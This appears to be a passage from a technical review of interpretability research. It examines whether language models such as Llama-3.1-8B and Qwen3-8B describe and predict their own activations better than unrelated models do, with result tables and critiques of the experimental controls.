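The self-explainer leads Qwen3-8B by about 29 points when trained on little data and by 6 when trained on all of it. Most of the early lead therefore comes from a better starting point. Llama-3.1-8B scores 40 without any training for the task, which is higher than Qwen3-8B scores after training on little data. The self-explainer also gets better simulator scores at small sample sizes, for all three kinds of vector.

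Li, Guo and colleagues speculate that the self-explainer needs so few examples because it reuses circuits it already has and only has to learn to connect them to its descriptions. This fits Pepper and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of training came from a constant vector that carries no information about any particular feature. But the random projection could also explain much of Qwen3-8B's slow start. Qwen3-8B had to fit a matrix of 16.8 million entries for each layer, and the smallest sample had 1,024 examples. A fairer test would start Qwen3-8B from a projection fitted on unlabelled text and then compare the learning curves.

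The paper's claim that self-explanation is about a hundred times more data-efficient than a lookup is also generous. The self-explainer with 1,024 features per layer performs about as well as a lookup with 32,000, a factor of about 30. The lookup with all the features, over a hundred times as many, scores about 4 points higher than the self-explainer with 1,024.

The saving matters less if labels are cheap. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same rates, labels for the roughly four million features in this experiment would cost between $3,500 and $23,000. A well-funded lab could buy them, and Qwen3-8B would then be only 6 points behind on held-out features. The head start would matter more for questions whose answers are expensive to obtain.

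### One target and one unrelated rival

A real self-advantage is likely, but its size is uncertain. The main experiment has only one target model, so general skill at writing feature descriptions could account for the 6-point lead. However, Qwen3-8B is hardly a weak baseline, since it trained on about 36 trillion tokens to Llama's 15 trillion. In a smaller replication with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target, Llama-3.1-8B was the unrelated explainer and scored below the copy of Gemma.

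The comparison with Qwen3-8B also can't show what causes the advantage. Identical weights are apparently unnecessary, since Llama-3-8B did about as well as the copy.

The models are also small. Pepper and colleagues found that self-interpretation improved steadily in Qwen-2.5 models from 7B to 72B parameters. To separate this from a general gain in ability, they also had each model describe the same topics without naming them. The gap between the self-interpretation scores and this baseline narrowed as the models grew. But they didn't train an unrelated explainer on the same vectors. Larger models may be better at describing any vector, so the self-advantage could shrink or stay the same even as the scores rise.

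Both explainers learned to predict what GPT-4o-mini would write about a feature, which limits what the judge can reveal. An explainer would get no credit from the judge for finding something true that is missing from the labels. It could get some from the simulator, but the simulator also learned from these labels. The test with newly written texts, which Pepper and colleagues used, would be a useful addition because it checks a description against the feature itself. Its results can also differ from those of recognition tests, since a broad description may correctly identify many texts that activate a feature and still be too vague to produce new ones. Li, Guo and colleagues did not run this test on Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B.

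Finally, fine-tuning makes the explainer a different model from the target, so its skill might come from the changes to its weights. The evidence suggests that large changes aren't needed. Li, Guo and colleagues trained another copy with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them. It scored 50.6 on full activations and 34.0 on activation differences, slightly above the fully fine-tuned copy. Pepper and colleagues compared a LoRA explainer with a frozen model that had a trained map in front of it. The two identified 81.6% and 82.9% of Wikipedia topics correctly, and scored 62.3% and 59.2% on a set of SAE features from the company Goodfire. A frozen Llama model can therefore describe its own vectors about as well as a fine-tuned one. Neither paper tests a frozen Qwen3-8B with a trained map on the same vectors, which would show how much of the remaining advantage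 comes from the unmodified target.

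## Predicting what happens when activations or inputs are changed

Li, Guo and colleagues could score their explainers' descriptions only indirectly, by comparing them with labels written by another model or by checking how well a simulator could predict the target's activity from them. Two other experiments in the same paper test predictions that can be checked directly by running the target. The explainer predicts how the target's answer will change when a researcher alters the target's activations or deletes part of its prompt. Both experiments use the crossed design, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each trained to predict itself and the other.

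Each target's own copy outperformed the other model by 7 to 25 points. But much of this advantage doesn't seem to come from reading activations. In the activation experiment, a copy that was never given the activation still outperformed the other model, which was given it, and the prompt experiment supplied no activations.

### Putting Rome in place of Paris

Activation patching is a way to find which activations are responsible for a model's answer. For example, a model that reads "Paris is the capital of" should continue with "France". A researcher runs the model on "Rome is the capital of" and saves the activation at "Rome". She then runs it on the Paris sentence, replacing the activation at "Paris" with the saved one. If the answer becomes "Italy", the replaced activation carried the city's identity. If the answer is still "France", the model had that information somewhere else.

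The outcome depends heavily on the layer. Early on, the name is stored at its own token. Attention then copies it to later tokens, after which overwriting the original makes less difference. In the test data for Llama, patching the last token of the subject changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases in the first eight layers, but in only 21 of 77 cases in the last eight. (Li, Guo and colleagues selected cases to balance the data, so these are not the natural rates.)

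The sentence pairs come from CounterFact, a public collection of factual statements, with a list of permitted answers added to each prompt. Each patch covers a block of consecutive layers, eight for Llama and nine for Qwen, and uses the average of the second sentence's activations over that block. The explainer gets the first sentence, the position of the patch and the averaged activation, which takes the place of a word in its prompt. It then has to write either that the answer would remain "France" or that it would change to something else, such as "Italy". The explainer doesn't see the second sentence, so it can learn that the other city is Rome only from the activation.

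An exact match requires the explainer to get the whole prediction right. Li, Guo and colleagues also scored its two parts separately: whether the answer changes, and what the target answers after the patch. For the first part they used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for changed and unchanged cases. On balanced data, an explainer that always made the same prediction would score about 33, and one that guessed at random would score about 50.

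| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Changed or not (F1) | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, without the activation | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, without the activation | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
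| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

On exact match, each model predicts its own outcomes better than the other model does, by 9.9 points for Qwen and 6.9 for Llama. The crossed formula gives a self-advantage of 8.4 points. General skill can't explain this advantage, since the Qwen explainer averages only about 1.5 points higher than the Llama explainer across the two targets. Llama's outcomes are harder to predict, and even the Llama explainer scored higher on Qwen (54.1) than on itself (48.6). Comparing one explainer across the two targets would therefore have suggested that Llama understands Qwen better than itself.

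The untrained copies scored 5.0 and 3.2, even though Li, Guo and colleagues wrote the prompts so that the models would nearly always answer in the right format. Carrying out a computation evidently doesn't enable a model to predict how a patch would alter it. Nearly all the skill came from training, and the unrelated explainer learned most of it too, so the self-advantage is a difference in how much the two models learned from the same examples.

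### The same test without the activation

Li, Guo and colleagues then retrained the self-explainers with one piece of the input missing. Leaving out the layer or the token position made little difference, probably because the explainer can infer both. Given the activation and the sentence, Llama learned to identify the layers and token that the activation came from with 98.7% accuracy.

Leaving out the activation cost the self-explainers 4.1 points when Qwen was the target and 3.4 when Llama was. The activation therefore does carry something that the explainers use. But the self-explainers still scored higher without it than the other model did with it:

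Target Qwen: 59.9 − 54.1 = 5.8 points, or 59% of the original lead of 9.9

Target Llama: 45.2 − 41.7 = 3.5 points, or 51% of the original lead of 6.9

More than half of the self-explainer's advantage on exact match remains when it is not given the activation. The share varies more when the two parts of the task are scored separately. For naming the answer after the patch, 57% of the advantage remains with Qwen as the target and 46% with Llama. For judging whether the answer changes, 41% remains with Qwen and none with Llama, where the unrelated explainer scores 75.1 and the self-explainer without the activation scores 73.9.

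A copy of the target can do well without the activation because the patch changes nothing in about half of the cases, and the right prediction is then the target's original answer. Even when that answer is wrong, a copy is likely to make the same mistake. An explainer that always wrote "unchanged" and always gave the target's original answer would match exactly in about 49% of Llama's test cases, slightly more than the self-explainer did with the activation. The self-explainer was clearly not doing this, because its F1 score would then have been about 33, but the comparison shows how much familiarity with the target's ordinary answers could help in this test.

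The position of the patch also reveals much about the outcome. Li, Guo and colleagues balanced the data to stop explainers from relying on position, but their published counts show that a strong pattern remained. A simple rule could predict whichever outcome was more common in the training data for each combination of token type and layer block. This rule treats the alternative answers in the prompt alike, since only the activation could reveal which of them belongs to the second sentence. On Llama's test cases, it gets an F1 score of about 74, almost the same as the copy without the activation and only a point below the unrelated explainer with it.

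Correctly predicting whether the answer changes is weak evidence that either model can interpret an activation. Naming the new answer is a better test, because the explainer has to work out that the missing city is Rome, but the list of permitted answers still leaves only a few countries to guess from. The experiment would be more informative if it reported the changed cases separately and dropped the list.

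A proponent of privileged access could reply that the copy has the target's internals even when it isn't given an activation. It processes the same sentence with nearly the same weights, so its own activations resemble the target's, and it may use them to predict what a patch would do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly attributes the advantage found in earlier work on self-prediction to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but not to any awareness of its own processing.

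That reply may well be correct, but it changes the claim. If a copy can predict the target by reading the same text, that doesn't show it can interpret a vector taken from the target. An auditor who wanted to know the target's original answer could also run the target.

### The run that is missing

Li, Guo and colleagues removed the activation only from the self-explainers. They don't report how well Llama predicts Qwen, or Qwen predicts Llama, without the activation, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from reading the activation better.

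The lead has two parts. One is the lead that the self-explainer would have if neither model saw the activation. The other is the extra benefit that the self-explainer gets from seeing it. If u is the unknown score of Llama predicting Qwen without the activation, then

9.9 = (59.9 − u) + [4.1 − (54.1 − u)]

The first bracket is the lead without any activation. The second is the self-explainer's gain from the activation minus the other model's gain. Different values of u divide the same 9.9 points in very different ways:

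| Hypothetical score of Llama without the activation | Lead without any activation | Lead from using the activation better |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 54.1 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 57.0 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

If u is 50.0, the activation helps both models equally and the whole self-advantage comes from resemblance to the target. If u is 54.1, Qwen's activation doesn't help Llama at all. A higher value would mean the activation hurt Llama, which could happen if a poorly fitted projection turned it into noise.

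Unless the activation worsened the other model's performance, a better reading of the activation accounts for at most 4.1 of the 9.9 points when Qwen is the target, and at most 3.4 of the 6.9 points when Llama is. The rest would come from the explainer's resemblance to the target. Two more training runs, one for each pair, would resolve this question for these models.

Another control would be to give the self-explainer an activation from an unrelated sentence. If its predictions changed to match that activation, it would be using the activation, and if they stayed the same, it would be relying on the text.

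### Removing a hint from a question

The other experiment changes the prompt instead of the activations. Li, Guo and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and added a hint that pointed to one of the four answers. They used hints like "The answer is B" for Qwen and "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B" for Llama, so that each target would change its answer often enough, but not always. The explainer receives the question and the hint, and predicts how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed.

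The Llama model in this experiment is the instruction-tuned version, which is also the one in the hint explainer that Transluce published.

| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Changed or not (F1) | Letter named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
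| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 |

The self-explainer leads by 25.3 points on exact match when Qwen is the target and by 7.1 when Llama is. Qwen is the stronger explainer overall, by about 9 points, which increases its lead when it explains itself and reduces Llama's. The crossed formula removes that difference and gives a self-advantage of 16.2 points, nearly twice as large as in the patching experiment.

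The larger figure says nothing about interpreting activations, because the explainer doesn't receive any. The inputs to the two tasks are

patching: first sentence, token, layers, activation

hints: question, hint

The hint experiment tests self-prediction, and a copy of the target has an obvious way to succeed. Whether the explainer writes "would change to" or "would remain unchanged from", the letter that follows is always the target's answer without the hint. A copy can find that letter by ignoring the hint and answering the question. An unrelated model that does the same gets its own answer, which is wrong whenever the two models disagree. Training can teach an unrelated model some of the target's habits, but is unlikely to teach it the target's answer to every exam question.

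An explainer that knows which letter the target would choose without the hint can also often predict whether the hint will change the answer, by checking whether the two letters match. Li, Guo and colleagues observe that when a target's answer stays the same, it is typically because the hint agreed with the answer it would have given anyway. With Llama as the target, the self-explainer's lead is larger for naming the letter (7.5 points) than for judging whether the answer changes (2.9 points).

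The untrained copies again score below 10 on exact match. They could presumably have answered the same questions if asked normally, so they failed because they couldn't ignore the hint when asked to imagine it gone. Fine-tuning may have taught them to do this without giving them any new insight into themselves.

### When a different hint reverses a result

The result with Llama as the target is fragile. In another version of the paper, which used a terser hint for Llama of the form "Hint: B", Qwen predicted Llama's outcomes better than Llama did, by 33.1 to 18.2. The trained Llama even scored lower than the untrained one (21.0). With Qwen as the target, the self-explainer still scored much higher, by 62.7 to 14.6.

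In that version, Li, Guo and colleagues claim only that each explainer predicts itself better than it predicts the other model. This is true of the scores, but Qwen's outcomes may have been easier for any competent explainer to predict.

The crossed formula gives 16.6 points, almost the same as before, but it doesn't fix the problem with the result. Llama named the right letter for its own outcomes only 24.9% of the time, about what guessing among four letters would achieve. An explainer that has learned so little will score badly on both targets, so its scores can't show which target is easier, as the formula requires. The untrained Llama had a similar weakness, since its choice of letter looked better than chance but merely repeated the letter in the hint 81.9% of the time.

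The later scores are more credible evidence of self-prediction because both explainers learned the task. But the reversal shows that a 7-point self-advantage can depend on details such as the wording of a hint. The paper's standard errors, about 1 point for these scores, don't capture such variation because they cover only the sampling of test questions.

Later results on self-prediction are mixed. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as predictors of themselves and each other on a much wider range of prompt edits, and found no self-advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour predicted it better than other models' explanations.

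Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether activations help predict the effect of editing a prompt. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of a target model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change that behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error once in 30 attempts. Opus could also consult an Activation Oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or SAE features, all of which read the target's activations. None of them made its predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone.

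The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions almost never stated that one caused the other. An explainer that takes the activation as input and is trained directly on the outcomes of edits might do better, but neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Li, Guo and colleagues trained one for the hint task.

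## Whether similar activations, rather than the same architecture, explain the advantage

A copy of Llama-3.1-8B shares its target's weights, architecture and activations, and any of these could explain its lead over Qwen3-8B. Testing explainers that share only some of them helps show which ones matter. If identical weights matter, a sibling model should do worse than the copy. If architecture matters, a separately trained model with the target's architecture should beat one with a different architecture. If similar activations matter, an unrelated explainer should improve once it has a good map from the target's activation space into its own.

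Sibling models interpret a model's activations about as well as a copy of the model does, and a good mapping between activation spaces closes much of the gap for other models. Both results favour similar activations as the explanation, though nobody appears to have tested the effect of architecture on its own.

### Siblings do as well as the copy

Llama-3-8B has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B but different weights, because Meta trained the later model further on longer texts and more languages. Li, Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, after the same fine-tuning, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as the copy of Llama-3.1-8B did, with a judge score of 77.0 against 76.2. The two also scored within a point of each other on the three simulator tests, so identical weights gave no measurable benefit.

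The instruction-tuned sibling, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 77.1 with the judge but was 2 to 3 points behind the copy on the simulator tests.

An explainer built for a sibling model can pick up information that the explainer's own weights don't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied a base model's explainer, unchanged, to three fine-tuned versions of that model, each of which concealed a word. All three versions were given the same text, but the explainer's output was different for each. The explainer had not learned any of the concealed words in training, so the differences must have come from the activations.

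These results rule out only the strictest version of the weights explanation, in which the advantage requires identical weights. A sibling's weights are still close to the target's, and close weights produce similar activations.

### Measuring the similarity

Li, Guo and colleagues measured how closely each explainer's activations matched the target's in two ways. In the formulas, hᴱ is the explainer's activation and hᴹ the target's, for the same text x, layer ℓ and token t:

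dot-product similarity = average over x, ℓ, t of ⟨ hᴱ(x,ℓ,t) , hᴹ(x,ℓ,t) ⟩

SAE-pattern similarity = average over ℓ, v, x of corrₜ( ⟨hᴱ(x,ℓ,t), v⟩ , ⟨hᴹ(x,ℓ,t), v⟩ )

The first measure tests whether the two vectors point the same way. The second takes a feature direction v from the target and checks whether both models' activations line up with it on the same tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues report the first measure as percentages, which suggests that they divided by the vectors' lengths, because a plain dot product has no upper limit. The printed formula omits this step.

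| Explainer | Dot-product similarity | SAE-pattern similarity | Held-out features (judge) | Full activations (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 93.7% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 88.6% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after a pre-trained projection | 21.5% | 54.3% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Scores on full activations fall as similarity falls, and Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that alignment between activations predicts how well a model can explain the target. But there are only four explainers, and they would rank the same way if shared training data were the cause, since the three Llama models have very similar training and Qwen3-8B does not. The 70B model is also an exception on held-out features, where its simulator score matches the copy's (45.2 against 45.1) despite a dot-product similarity of only 21.5%.

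The figures for Qwen3-8B and the 70B model aren't comparable, because Li, Guo and colleagues fitted a map before measuring the 70B model's similarity but not before measuring Qwen3-8B's. Separately trained models generally use different coordinates, so comparing their vectors directly would give a value near zero even if they represented everything in the same way. For example, if one model represents "city" as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), the dot product is 0, but a map that swaps the two entries of one vector makes them identical. The 0.1% therefore shows that Qwen3-8B can't use Llama's vectors as they are, but it doesn't measure how much the two models' representations have in common.

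A fairer measure would compare which texts have similar activations within each model, since that doesn't depend on the coordinates. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) counted how many of each text's nearest neighbours were the same in two models' activation spaces. For three small models from different companies, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the overlap was between 0.19 and 0.43. For untrained networks, which he could test for only one other pair of models, it was 0.05 to 0.06. Unrelated models therefore seem to share a good deal of structure that a raw dot product would miss.

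The choice of measure matters even among measures that ignore rotation. On centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common one, the untrained pair scored above 0.8, and the same pair scored below 0.02 after training. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large entries in the trained models' activations.

### Giving the 70B model a translation

Llama-3.1-70B provides better evidence than the correlation does, because Li, Guo and colleagues trained it twice and changed only the starting point of its projection. In one run the projection started at random values. In the other they first fitted it on ordinary web text, with no feature labels, by minimising

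‖ hᴱ(x,ℓ,t) − Πℓ hᴹ(x,ℓ,t) ‖

so that the projected activation came as close as possible to the 70B model's own activation on the same token. They trained the 70B model with LoRA, so the LoRA copy of the target is the right comparison.

| Test | 70B, random start | 70B, pre-trained start | Copy of the target (LoRA) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out features (judge) | 63.9 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 84% |
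| Held-out features (simulator) | 39.5 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 93% |
| Full activations (simulator) | 12.6 | 33.8 | 50.6 | 56% |
| Activation differences (simulator) | 12.2 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 39% |

A random matrix that maps 4,096 entries to 8,192 almost certainly loses no information, so the 70B model could in principle have recovered everything in the vector. But the vector reached it in a format it had never seen, and most of its deficit on held-out features came from the lack of a mapping from that format to its own activations.

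This gain probably overstates the benefit of pre-training, because Li, Guo and colleagues also trained the projection with LoRA, which can make only a limited correction to a matrix. The random projection therefore stayed largely random. But the pre-trained map may have been a poor one, which could have understated the benefit. The formula pairs layers by number, so it matches layer 16 of the 32-layer target with layer 16 of an 80-layer model. Pairing layers at similar relative depths might have closed more of the gap on full activations.

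The 70B model comes close to the copy on single features despite being a separate model with more than twice as many layers, so neither shared weights nor the same size is necessary for this. But it shares the target's training regimen and most of its design, and its greater general ability may compensate for some loss in translating the target's activations.

Qwen3-8B had no pre-trained map, and it may not have had a projection either. In their main text, Li, Guo and colleagues say that Qwen3-8B and the 70B model needed a randomly initialised projection because their vectors differ in length from the target's. But in the appendix they give Qwen3-8B and the target the same width, 4,096, and they say they add a projection only when the widths differ. If Qwen3-8B had no projection, overfitting in the projection can't explain its collapse on full activations, although its own first layers were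 trained and could have overfitted in the same way. With or without a projection, Qwen3-8B had to learn to interpret Llama's activations from the labelled features alone.

This also undermines a comparison of architecture with training. Li, Guo and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B as similar to the target in architecture but different in training, and the 70B model as the reverse. On held-out features, Qwen3-8B scores 6 points higher than the 70B model with a randomly initialized projection, but 4 points lower than the 70B model with a pre-trained one. The ranking depends on the projection, so it can't show whether architecture or training matters more.

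### When a sibling beats the copy

In a smaller replication, Li, Guo and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target and scored descriptions of its SAE features with the judge.

| Explainer | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B (the copy) | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 |
| Lookup, same layer only | 33.1 |
| Lookup, all layers | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained (SelfIE) | 24.1 |

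The copy beats Llama-3.1-8B by 9 points, but the instruction-tuned Gemma beats the copy by nearly 14, so a closer match to the target doesn't always make a better explainer. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that the abilities Gemma gained from instruction tuning outweighed any slight misalignment with the target. They don't explain why the same kind of tuning made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B's judge score.

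The comparison with Llama is also less informative than it looks. Llama-3.1-8B scored barely higher than the lookups, so it may have learned little more than to retrieve similar labels. It was also a base model, without instruction tuning. If tuning had raised Llama's score as much as it raised Gemma's, Llama would have scored about 48, higher than the copy. Li, Guo and colleagues didn't test an instruction-tuned Llama on Gemma's features.

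### Llama's activations in Ministral

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues reported the largest gap between a copy of the target model and an unrelated explainer. They used latent interpretation tuning, which fine-tunes an explainer to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage, one vector for each token. The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the explainer was either a copy of it or Ministral-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Mistral. They then asked kinds of factual questions that the training data didn't cover, such as the currency of a country named in the passage. The last column below gives results for Ministral explaining its own activations.

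| Question | Target Llama, explainer Llama | Target Llama, explainer Ministral | Target Ministral, explainer Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

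The scores are the share of correct answers. Ministral's scores on Llama are for layer 15 only, while the others are averages over layers 1 to 15. This difference hardly matters, because the Llama explainer's scores for layer 15 are still between 0.30 and 0.83.

Ministral does well on its own activations, so it can learn the task and has the facts it needs. It named the right currency 85% of the time when given the passage as text without activations, but never when given Llama's activations. The failure must therefore lie in reading Llama's activations.

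Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also tested an explainer without a translation. They trained Ministral directly on Llama's activations and left it to adapt. They did fit an affine map for Patchscopes, which leaves the explainer untrained. With Patchscopes, Ministral averaged 0.08 across the six questions and Llama averaged 0.12. The gap nearly disappears only because both explainers fail, so these scores are weak evidence about the value of the map.

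### Explainers with a learned map

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* gives unrelated explainers much more help. It puts an adapter between the target and the explainer, a small network that turns one activation into a series of vectors the explainer can read as if they were words. Training has two stages:

1. The explainer stays frozen while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text that the target had read. This takes about 469,000 short texts and no labels.
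2. The adapter and a LoRA correction to the explainer learn together to answer about 950,000 questions on those texts.

A self-explainer goes through the same two stages with its own adapter, which makes the comparison fair. The results below are for activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning.

| Explainer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
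|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the copy) | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as the target but scores only about 0.01 lower than the copy on both measures, and Qwen3-14B scores slightly higher than the copy. Copies generally scored higher across the targets tested, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes self-explanation and cross-model explanation as "largely comparable" based on confidence intervals. Llama's remaining lead over Qwen3-4B comes from questions about facts (0.295 against 0.265 on ROUGE-L). Qwen3-4B scores marginally higher on classification and summaries.

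Describing activations was also largely a separate skill from reading a particular model's vectors. In one test, Qwen3-4B learned to answer questions about its own activations. The LoRA correction was then frozen, and only a new adapter was trained for Llama. The explainer scored 0.257 on ROUGE-L, against 0.274 with full training. In the reverse test, a correction learned on Llama's activations scored slightly higher on Qwen's activations than one learned on Qwen's own (0.260 against 0.254).

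These results are limited evidence about similar activations. The adapter has about 241 million parameters and is nonlinear, so it may do much of the interpretation itself, and a network that flexible could translate between quite dissimilar spaces. The questions are also about the contents of a text of at most 64 tokens, so an explainer can answer them by recovering the text, without learning anything else about the target.

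A simpler map was enough in Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, at least within one family. They trained Gemma-3-27B to describe its own SAE features, then used it on features from the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3. The map from a smaller model's activation x is

A(x) = Wx + b

and they fitted it on unlabelled text, pairing layers about a quarter of the way through each model. A feature is a direction added to an activation, so what the explainer needs is the change that the direction v causes:

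A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv

The constant b cancels, and the 27B model can describe the smaller model's features without any labels for them. It may also tolerate some information loss from the map, because it is the best of the three models at explaining features. On a broad sample of their own features, the 1B, 4B and 27B models' descriptions agreed with the reference label about 20%, 38% and 52% of the time. All three models use the same tokenizer and come from the same developer, so a map between model families might lose more information.

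An accurate map doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can use the result. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a network to map activations from one model to another. For the three pairs of decoder-only models, the mapped vector was closest to the right one of 20 candidates in 45% to 50% of cases, against 5% by chance. He then inserted the mapped vectors while the receiving model was generating text. The text moved towards the right question in 23.3% of trials for Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, and in none for the two pairs in which Mistral-7B was the receiver. The study had only 30 trials per pair, but *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) also found that high measured similarity did not make a translated activation usable, and suggests that the translated vector was too far from the one it replaced.

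The receiver was untrained in both studies. Fine-tuning may help an explainer work despite an imperfect translation, which would explain why unrelated explainers do so much better in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*.

### What would isolate architecture

No published experiment appears to have used an explainer that has the target's exact architecture but was trained from a different random initialization. *Activation Oracles* (2025) covers only explainers that share both the target's architecture and its base model, so its design can't separate the effect of similar activations from that of the same architecture.

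The existing evidence on architecture is indirect. Qwen3-4B could read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models through an adapter, so a different architecture doesn't greatly hinder reading. It is less clear whether the same architecture helps. Cárdenas Piepereit compared his three decoder-only models with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions. The decoder-only models resembled one another more than they resembled FLAN-T5 when measured by CKA, but the two ranges of similarity overlapped when measured by shared neighbours. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, so even a clear difference couldn't have been attributed to architecture alone.

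A separately trained model with Llama-3.1-8B's architecture would be most informative if it were tested on Llama's vectors both with and without a good map into its own activation space. If similar activations fully explain the advantage, then without the map this model should do about as badly as Qwen3-8B, and with the map it should do about as well as the copy of Llama.

Instead of training a twin from scratch, which would take a lot of compute, a researcher could run a control that needs less. They could randomly rotate the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and adjust the weights so that its outputs stayed the same. The rotated copy would have the original's architecture, knowledge and skill, but the dot-product similarity between its activations and the original's would be near zero. Fine-tuning the copy on the original's features without a map would show how much of Qwen3-8B's deficit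 comes from unfamiliar coordinates alone.

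## Whether the explainer reports the target's knowledge or its own

A good map between activation spaces helps an explainer read another model's activations, but a correct answer doesn't show that the information came from those activations. As in the example of Alice's country, the explainer may have recovered only a name and supplied the rest from its own weights.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested how much of explainers' success could come from their own knowledge. When they taught a target model facts about invented people, explainers that hadn't learned those facts rarely reported them, except when a person's name made the facts easy to guess. Whether an explainer draws on its own knowledge matters most for self-explainers, because they start with the same facts as their targets.

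### Answering from the text alone

The first test uses the same six kinds of factual question as the test of Ministral on Llama's activations. Examples include the currency of a country and the sport an athlete plays. The trained explainer again gets one vector for every token of the passage that the target reads, while the untrained copy, which uses Patchscopes, gets a single vector. The text-only baseline is the same model without training for the task, and it gets the passage and the question as text. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears within the first 20 tokens.

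| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained explainer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained copy (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The scores are averages over the six kinds of question, and each model explains its own activations. The trained explainer ties with the text-only baseline for Llama and scores 7 points below it for Ministral.

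The tie depends partly on how the topics are averaged. Llama's trained explainer did significantly better than the baseline on athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and sports (0.84 against 0.76), and significantly worse on the country a food comes from. The average gives the 36 questions about food the same weight as the 1,344 about positions. If every question counted equally, the trained explainer would score about 0.71 against the baseline's 0.66 with Llama, and about 0.66 against 0.69 with Ministral. Llama's lead may not come from the activations, because training taught the explainer to answer briefly, while the untrained baseline may sometimes have reached the right word only after the 20-token limit.

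The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran the Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel on several processors, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the text-only score.

The trained explainer never sees the passage, so it has to get at least the name of the country or athlete from the activations. But a high score on these questions shows only that the input can still be recovered from the activations, not whether the target has added anything to it.

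### Rebuilding the text from the activations

To find out how much of the input is recoverable, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the input text from the target's layer 15 activations. They trained them on 8.8 million web passages and tested them on the six kinds of factual question, which the training data didn't include.

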